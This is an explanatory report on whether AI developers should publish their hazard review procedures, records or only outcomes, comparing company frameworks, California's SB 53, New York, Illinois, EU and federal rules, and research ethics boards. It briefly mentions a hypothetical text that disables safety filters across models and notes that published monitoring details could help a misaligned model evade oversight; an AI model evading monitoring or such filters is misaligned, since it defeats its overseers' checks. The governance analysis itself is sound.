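# Should AI Developers Publish Their Hazard Review Procedures or Only the Outcomes?

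## What a hazard review is and which parts can be published

A hazard review is the process by which an AI developer decides whether a model, research finding or dataset is too dangerous to build, use or release. In September 2023, AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Companies give these frameworks their own titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

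Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how much of a hazard review outsiders should see. A single review produces more than procedures and outcomes, as a hypothetical case can show.

### One model under review

Suppose a developer has finished training a language model called Heron and wants to sell access to it. The developer's reviewers first list the ways Heron could contribute to severe harm. Each plausible route from one of the model's abilities to a catastrophe is called a threat model. The most common ones in the frameworks METR compared are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research by working at the level of a human expert. Some companies add others, such as large-scale manipulation of elections or models that copy themselves across servers. Heron's reviewers worry most about biological weapons.

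Next they set thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or change its decision. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than the tools of 2021 would have. It reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Heron's developer copies the High wording before any testing, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the score.

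The reviewers then test Heron by giving forty novices a set of planning tasks. Half of them work with Heron and half with only a search engine. The Heron group completes 60% of the steps, compared with 35% for the others. A careless test can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so seven of the twelve companies in METR's survey say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This can be hard to do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its online log of changes to its framework that some of its evaluations in the framework's first year had lacked basic techniques for getting the best answers out of a model.

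Heron has crossed the threshold, so the reviewers examine its safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, through filters that block dangerous questions and answers and stricter checks on customers who want the filters loosened for legitimate work. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who stole them could run Heron without filters. The reviewers try to break both kinds of safeguard and estimate the risk that remains.

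Someone then has to approve or refuse the release. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues criticize. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework the group works under.

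At Heron's developer, the chief executive and the head of safety decide whether to release the model, and the board can overrule them. A review can end in refusal, at least on paper, since METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks. In Heron's case, the two approve release with filters. One biologist on the review team objects in writing that a trial with forty novices is too small to show how much help Heron gives.

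The last step is the announcement, when the developer publishes the model along with a system card, which summarizes the model's tests, results and safeguards. One example is OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026. OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A developer may also issue periodic risk reports, in which it argues how much risk its current models pose and why. Anthropic commits to issuing one every three to six months, on a separate schedule from its system cards, and to explaining in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

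### Reviews of research findings

Some reviews concern research findings rather than products. Suppose the team attacking Heron's filters finds a short piece of text that switches them off, and the same text works on rival companies' models. The developer can patch Heron and release it, but it still has to decide whether to publish the finding. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) distinguishes overseeing the release of models from overseeing the publication of research, because people can misuse a finding even without access to the model it came from.

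Information that could do harm by spreading is usually called an "infohazard". The AI company Conjecture, which was concerned above all with ideas that make AI systems more capable, published its rules for handling infohazards in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Each project's leader and a company-wide coordinator together label the project secret (for named individuals only), private (for certain groups) or public. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A project can move from private to public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

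Conjecture defended this caution with arithmetic. If each person who knows a secret has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that thirty people all keep it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% per person, the chance is only about 74%.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal version. A committee, normally with an independent reviewer and an outside expert on it, would have to put five things in writing before anyone could withhold a finding:

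- who could misuse it, and how
- how likely and how large the harm is
- whether a partial release would be safe enough
- what level of disclosure applies
- when to reconsider

The committee would then sign a public log entry stating that a restriction exists and what category of material it covers, but the finding would stay secret.

### Four things a developer can publish

By this point Heron's developer has four different kinds of thing in its files.

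| | What it is | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Review procedure | The standing rules: who decides, by what criteria, on what evidence, and who can overrule them | The biology threshold, and the rule that the chief executive and the head of safety decide and the board can overrule them |
| Review record | The documents of one particular review: evidence, reasons, objections, votes | The internal memo on the novice trial, with the biologist's written objection |
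| Outcome | The decision, and the results that the developer reports with it | "Heron crossed the biology threshold; we are releasing it with filters" |
| Artifact | The thing under review, or material that reviewers used | Heron's weights, the exact planning tasks, the text that switches off the filters |

It can publish any one of these without the others. If it published its rules but kept the record private, a reader would know who had approved Heron but not that a biologist had objected. If it announced that it had found a way around everyone's filters but withheld the text, other companies would be warned and attackers would learn little they could use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did much the same in December 2026, when they disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld their methods. Conjecture published its rules for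 handling secrets without the secrets themselves, and cut the section on how it stores them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitments on what it will publish and what it will document internally. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. Under a separate heading on internal transparency, it promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The public therefore reads an explanation that OpenAI wrote for publication, which may match the internal record closely, but outsiders cannot compare the two.

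AI researchers were choosing which parts of their work to publish long before they had safety frameworks. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) described publication as several separate decisions and noted that labs often publish results without the models, data and source code others would need to repeat the work.

A developer can also publish part of a document by redacting it, which means removing sensitive passages before publication. Anthropic lists four main grounds for redacting its risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to aiming for a brief justification, but warns that many of the justifications will be very general.

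Developers can also choose who sees a procedure and when. Navaie sets out four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, where the developer states at once that it is holding something back and why. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and their data on side effects but not the recipe for making the drug. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* suggested showing an internal policy to an outside auditor, who would then publish an opinion of it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of its framework, and it made the policy public in March.

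### Who reads what a developer publishes

Anyone can read a page that a company puts on its website. Members of the public, including researchers, journalists and customers, want to know whether they can trust the company. Regulators need grounds for deciding whether to intervene. Rival developers look for technical and commercial hints, and attackers look for weak points. The company's own staff can compare the page with what they saw at work.

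If Heron's system card fully described its filters, including the topics they cover and the signs of evasion they detect, a regulator could judge whether the filters were adequate. Researchers might find gaps and report them, but attackers might exploit the same gaps. A rival could copy the design, which would probably make the rival's models safer at some cost to the company that paid for the work.

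*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each type of information about models that companies use internally, for example to automate AI research. Figures on how much computing power a company gives these models would help outsiders judge how fast that automation is progressing, but would also reveal the company's strategy to competitors and might push them to speed up. Details of how a company monitors its models could help outside experts find faults, but could also help an adversary or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) evade the monitoring. The paper adds that a company that expects to publish what it finds about its own governance may prefer not to examine it closely.

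The conflict can arise before a model exists. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers whether companies should share the expected start and end dates of a large training run. Government testers, schools and job centers could use the dates to prepare, but competitors could use them to adjust their own launches.

A company can show its staff more than it shows other readers. Anthropic promises to give its final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted versions to all staff with regular clearance. Employees with the full text can then object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

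### The main positions

On one view, a developer owes the public only the outcomes, meaning its decision, its main test results and an account of its safeguards, and can keep private how it reached the decision. Keeping the rules for research findings private was probably normal, at least until recently. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues expected that most AI companies had infohazard policies and did not publish them.

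Others want developers to publish their procedures. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes rules that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, with reasonable redactions, and to certify that they follow the frameworks. Lying about compliance would be illegal. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

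Others would give the public a summary and trusted parties the details. The best-known example is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies promised public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share the withheld information with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield recommends a similar division, as do Charnock and colleagues.

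## What laws and company policies already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what AI developers must publish about their hazard reviews, but Congress has not. The European Union has a code of practice that most of the leading companies have signed. These rules require large developers to outline their review procedures and summarize the outcome for each model they release, but allow them to keep most of the review record private. Some companies promise to do more than the law requires, mainly by sharing unpublished material with their staff or chosen outsiders.

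### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

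SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. The law deals with catastrophic risks, roughly the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

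The publication rules are in one section of state law, which Public.law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and must follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
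3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
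8. identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
9. running the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The fourth and ninth items come closest to a full review procedure, but a developer only has to describe its "approach" to each item. The section does not explicitly require the framework to name the people who decide or explain what happens when they disagree. A developer might therefore write that "senior leaders review all assessments before deployment" and argue that it had covered the fourth item. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be as it carries out the law.

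The law also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Most of the report consists of basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

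Developers may change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose Heron's developer raises its biology threshold on June 1, so that Heron no longer crosses it, and releases the model on June 10. The developer has until July 1 to publish and justify the new threshold. Anyone who checks Heron's system card against the published framework on release day could be using the old threshold without knowing it.

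SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

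A developer can redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years.

Finally, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The law provides a confidential channel for the summaries and exempts them from public records requests. If Heron's developer spent six months using Heron to write its own software before selling access to the model, the state would receive summaries of any assessments it made of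 that use, but the public would have only the framework's general account of how the company handles internal use.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. But a large developer now breaks the law if it withdraws its framework altogether or quietly ignores it.

### What a developer can still keep private in California

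Heron's developer has a novice trial, a memo, a biologist's written objection and a decision by two executives. To comply with SB 53, it would publish its framework, including its approach to setting thresholds. In Heron's system card, it would summarize the trial and its result, describe the filters as a step it took under the framework, and state how far outsiders were involved.

The developer would not have to publish the memo. The section requires "summaries" of assessments and results, not the evidence itself, minutes, votes or dissenting opinions. A sentence reporting that Heron gave novices meaningful help with planning tasks might be enough. The developer could leave out the scores and the small size of the trial, which was what worried the biologist.

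The ban on misleading statements partly limits this. If the system card claimed that the whole review team had agreed on the strength of the evidence, the developer would be taking a serious legal risk. If the card omitted the objection, a prosecutor would have to argue that the omission made the summary misleading, and the developer could reply that it had weighed the objection and reasonably rejected it. The five-year rule would not guarantee that the developer kept the memo either, because it applies to text redacted from a published document, and the memo was never part of one.

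Two kinds of decision can fall entirely outside the release rules. The first is a decision not to release a model. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so if the executives had decided that Heron was too dangerous to sell, they would not have had to publish a report on it. The second is a decision about what to do with a research finding. SB 53's disclosures concern models, and the text that switches off every company's filters is not a model. Heron's developer could publish it, withhold it or share it with rivals without having to publicly explain its choice.

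### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

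The California and New York laws still differ in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. New York also adds an oversight office, and CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the New York law. These differences do little to change what the public can read, so a developer that already publishes what California requires should have little more to publish for New York.

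Illinois's SB 315, which passed in mid-2026, builds on the California and New York laws and goes further on outside checks. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California covers transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits.

Lawmakers in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included it, but it met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois requires developers to use one. For a review like Heron's, an outside evaluation could matter more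 than another published summary, since an auditor can ask for records that the company would never publish.

The three laws may work as a national rule even if Congress doesn't act, because the developers they cover have little reason to write a different framework for each state. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility that the laws' converging requirements will become a de facto standard.

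### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a framework much like the American ones and a report on each model. In the report, the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead.

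Developers send both documents, essentially unredacted, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But Measure 10.2 of the chapter requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

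A European official could read how Heron's developer reached its decision, but SB 53's publication rules give Californian officials no right to see this. Californian citizens, however, have a firmer right than Europeans to see the framework. CSIS lists publishing a safety framework, sometimes redacted or summarized, as one of four obligations common to all nine laws, bills and voluntary texts it compared. The EU's version is conditional, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition applies.

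American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over AI. The EU documents also cover harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and they apply to smaller models than the American laws do.

A company covered by SB 53 that also operates in the EU must already publish its framework online, where European readers can see it too. The European condition matters more for developers too small for SB 53, and for the model reports, which contain more reasoning than California requires in a transparency report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

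### Federal bills that would override the states

The Trump administration is trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt, or override, state AI laws it finds cumbersome. Only Congress or the courts can preempt SB 53. An attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years had already failed in Congress in 2025.

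Several drafts followed the White House's request. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released one that would override at least some state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main provision would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

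On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption, Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the preemption would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the broader June framework. It would still displace the state laws described above. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the preemption clause targets. States could no longer set their own rules on transparency about catastrophic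 risk, on auditing or on incident reports. They could still protect minors, apply their general laws and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

In exchange, the bill would require more of large developers than California does. They would still publish a framework and follow it, but it would have to meet minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official would write. An independent auditor would check their compliance every year, and they would have to publish the audit report with redactions. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

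The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether their safeguards were good enough. It could see unredacted materials and records at any time, so someone outside the company could read the biologist's objection to Heron's release. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The summary includes a requirement to publish the compliance audit, but none to publish the verifier's assessments.

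Some critics of the June draft now support this one. In a collection of endorsements on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes to the text.

By September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the Senate's own version, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published a text, so it is impossible to tell how much developers would have to disclose.

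None of this has yet changed what developers must disclose to the public. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse when the session ends in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won back the House, their own AI framework would probably replace the bipartisan deal as the basis for a federal law. Developers deciding what to publish this winter should therefore plan around the state laws, though a future federal law may replace SB 53.

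In the meantime, the federal government examines some models by agreement. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those agreements let officials test the models but do not require anyone to explain release decisions to the public.

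### How Anthropic decides

Company policies specify much of what the laws leave open, especially who decides. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, contains a five-step procedure for its risk reports.

In the first step, the experts drafting the report must explain how they chose which threats to study, present evidence of each model's capabilities and behavior, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. For each threat, they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and state whether the model has crossed a threshold. They then judge the overall risk. The policy does not specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic believes nobody can yet do so in much detail.

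In the second step, colleagues criticize the report, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The drafters may revise it in response. Anthropic will also "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments.

In the third step, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal comments and any outside ones before making their decision. In the fourth, they send the report, their decision, and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Heron were Anthropic's model, the biologist's objection could reach the board as one of these comments. However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the comments or sharing them with the employees who receive the full report.

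The fifth step is the exception for cases that rest largely on the risks of other companies' models. In these cases, the board and the trust must both give approval, so either can veto. If the risk from the industry as a whole is also high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The trust can also demand an outside review of a report at any time.

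Anthropic does not time its risk reports to match its releases, so a new model can come out between two reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks the company has already analyzed publicly, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model or the automation of AI research.

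The next risk report must then review any internal deployments of such models that no report has covered. It must discuss how the company decided on those deployments and whether the decisions still seem reasonable given what the company has learned since. Few other parts of the policy promise the public an account of how a particular decision was made.

Anthropic's policy includes some checks on the process. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter, including unfounded ones. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but not whether its decisions were right. The company publishes any change to the policy on or before the day it takes effect, while California allows a delay of up to 30 days.

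In a footnote, Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and states that separate compliance documents cover legal requirements such as SB 53's. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under that law, so Anthropic would not automatically breach that duty by skipping a step of its voluntary procedure. A false public claim to have followed the procedure could still fall under the ban on misleading statements.

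### How OpenAI and other companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, separates the people who advise from the person who decides. The staff who test a model send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for deeper testing if the results are unclear. When a model has reached the High threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. The group can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

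The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation. A board committee can review what happened, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, so these steps may have changed.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published less about the people involved. The table compares the four companies and gives the date of each version, since companies revise these documents often.

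| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Microsoft (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate" corporate governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
| On what evidence | Risk report, internal criticism and any outside comments | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Test results and a written case that the model is safe enough | Assessments before and after safeguards, with a written recommendation |
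| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve when the case relies heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise they are informed | The board | Nobody named | Nobody named, but the board has general oversight |
| What staff see | Full risk report for at least 200 employees; lightly redacted version for all with regular clearance | Summary of test results and the group's recommendation, on request | No commitment | No commitment, but staff can report concerns anonymously |
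| What the public sees | Redacted risk reports and system cards | Scope of testing, results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions | Model cards, and separate safety reports for some models | Summary information on capabilities, limitations and risk level |

The companies differ most on who can overrule a release. OpenAI's board can reverse any decision, but someone has to bring it to the board's attention and persuade it to act. Anthropic's board and trust receive every risk report with the internal criticism attached, but the procedure gives them a formal vote in only one situation. OpenAI's directors therefore have clearer power to act on a dissent, though Anthropic's are more likely to hear about one. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks don't make clear whether anyone can stop a release once the responsible body or executives have approved it.

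Staff access varies as much. OpenAI employees have to know that a review took place and ask for the summary, while Anthropic sends its report to staff without being asked. But Anthropic has become more restrictive. Until July 2026, its policy promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the possibility that some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely.

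SB 53 does not require any of these choices. Heron's developer could copy Anthropic's five steps or Microsoft's executive sign-off, and either way the law would require it to describe its approach and follow it. None of the four companies commits to publishing its reviewers' objections or the results of any votes they took.

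## Lessons from research ethics boards and biosafety committees

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, so there has been little time to see whether publication improves their decisions. Medicine and biology have had review committees since the 1970s. Their experience is relevant to three choices AI developers also face: whether to publish a committee's rules, a study's plan before the study begins, and the record of what the committee decided and why.

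In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve most medical research on human subjects before it begins. The board weighs the risks to volunteers against the knowledge the study could produce, and it can approve the study, require changes or reject it. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews an institution's work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, such as an experiment that puts a new gene into a virus.

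### What ethics boards must write down

Federal rules require institutional review boards (IRBs) to have written procedures and to keep minutes. The minutes must show who attended, how many members voted each way, why the board refused a study or demanded changes, and how it settled any dispute. The board must give researchers its decision in writing, with reasons if it refuses the study. But the rules do not require the board to publish its procedures or minutes.

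An IRB must record its reasons for refusing a study, but not for approving one. This would be a serious gap in a hazard review, because approval is what exposes outsiders to the risk. If Heron's developer followed the IRB standard, its minutes would have to mention the biologist's objection and how the executives dealt with it. If nobody had objected, the executives could have approved the release without recording a reason.

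Some ethics boards are more open than others. In Maryland, anyone can ask to inspect a board's final minutes, and the board has 30 days to comply, though it may remove confidential passages. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, which compares four countries around 2011, describes a website in England that carried most approved study plans. Finnish committees released their meeting notes only to people whose reasons for asking they accepted, and some of those notes referred to projects by code, without mentioning the topic.

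Many American boards publish their procedures voluntarily, and outsiders can search these for gaps. For *Flying Blind* (2024), Shum, Hey and colleagues collected manuals, checklists and templates from 35 nonprofit institutions, mostly from public websites, to see whether boards tell their members how to judge a study's scientific quality. This matters because a badly designed study puts volunteers at risk for little benefit. The researchers searched for keywords on 15 aspects of study design and counted an aspect as covered if it was mentioned once. Even so, only 53% of the institutions covered reducing bias, for example by blinding, and 10% covered controlling for confounders (outside factors that can distort a result).

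A keyword search of a board's manual cannot show how the board behaves. A board may ignore a thorough manual, or it may have a statistician who looks for confounders at every meeting even though its manual never mentions them. Still, the researchers found specific things to add to the manuals without seeing any confidential studies. Only one of the several commercial boards they asked for materials replied.

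### The case for opening the record

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wants research ethics boards to be open about much more than their rules. *Opening Closed Doors* (Lynch, 2018) classifies openness by audience, subject and mechanism, each of which can vary independently. A board could invite the researchers it reviews to its meetings, share its policies with other boards, or post redacted examples of its concerns for the public. Researchers can also publish their approved plans, consent forms and correspondence with the board themselves, without waiting for the board to act.

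The taxonomy would let Heron's developer split a general question about transparency into several smaller ones. For example, the developer could show its staff the biologist's objection but tell the public only that one reviewer dissented.

Lynch expects openness to make boards more accountable and consistent, and to let researchers study how they work. Boards could also copy one another's policies instead of writing their own from scratch, as institutions often have to do now.

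She also thinks that writing reasons down can change the decision. Interviewed by Evans (2019) in *Calls for IRB Transparency in a Closed-Door System*, she described giving an opinion in conversation and then finding that she could not justify it the same way on paper. Boards mostly talk until they reach a consensus, and she wondered whether they would always decide the same way if they had to justify their decisions in writing.

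The evidence for this is indirect. Lynch cites a 1981 study of US appeals courts, which publish only some of their opinions. A large share of the unpublished opinions failed basic standards, such as giving a rationale. But courts tend not to publish opinions in routine cases, which may need less explanation.

Nobody can yet test directly whether open boards protect volunteers better. Lynch, Anderson and Johnson (2023), in *Inclusive, engaged, and accountable institutional review boards*, note that there is still no validated and widely accepted measure of how well a board works. They suggest that a board's decisions should at least be reasonable, meaning that the board considered the relevant perspectives and key factors and gave a defensible justification. Outsiders can apply that standard only if they can read the justification.

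*Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification* reaches a related conclusion from the ethics of making demands on other people. It argues that a board makes a moral demand when it blocks or alters a study, and that the demand is legitimate only if the board could justify it to every rational, well-informed person who wanted to do the right thing. A board could meet this test without publishing its reasons. The argument also covers only restrictions, so it would apply to a developer that forbids its researchers to publish a finding, but not to the decision to release Heron.

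### Confidentiality, candor and lawsuits

One objection is that study plans can contain trade secrets or other sensitive information. Lynch answers that boards can redact such passages or publish cases later, when confidentiality matters less. In *Ethics Outside the Box*, a student essay from Harvard Medical School's bioethics program, Murphy adds that boards could publish only their approvals, but warns that this would undermine the transparency they were seeking.

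Redaction takes staff time, and boards often complain that they have too little of it. Lynch accepts that openness has drawbacks but thinks the benefits outweigh them. Murphy considers the extra work small because boards already keep minutes and other records.

That may be too optimistic. A group that Lynch founded to study research oversight tested several ways of building a library of past decisions for boards to consult. None met all its criteria, as Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* reported. The group concluded that boards would need to write summaries of their decisions as they made them. An AI developer that might want to publish its reasons later should probably write such summaries too, since its staff may struggle to reconstruct the reasons after a year.

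Reviewers might also speak less freely if outsiders can read what they said. Lynch agrees that people behave differently when their records are open, but she counts this in favor of openness. A reviewer who expects an audience might prepare more carefully but also keep quiet about a half-formed doubt. A board could make such silence less likely by publishing its reasons and the number of dissents without attaching names to remarks.

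Lawyers may also advise boards to write down as little as possible, since detailed minutes could become evidence if a study goes wrong. Lynch calls this a reasonable worry, but does not want boards to always work as if preparing for a lawsuit. Her paper suggests that the danger is modest. Some courts have kept IRB records out of litigation. A run of lawsuits over clinical trials caused alarm in the early 2000s, but such cases have remained fairly rare, partly because the federal rules give injured people no right of their own to sue.

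### What outsiders learn about a board

Even the researchers under review often learn little about a board's reasoning. Clapp, Gleason and Joffe (2017), in *Justification and authority in institutional review board decision letters*, analyzed letters in which American boards told researchers what to change. The boards frequently gave no reason. Many demands were replacement wording, procedural instructions or requests for missing information, and the researcher had to guess the ethical concern. The reasons boards did give varied a good deal in clarity.

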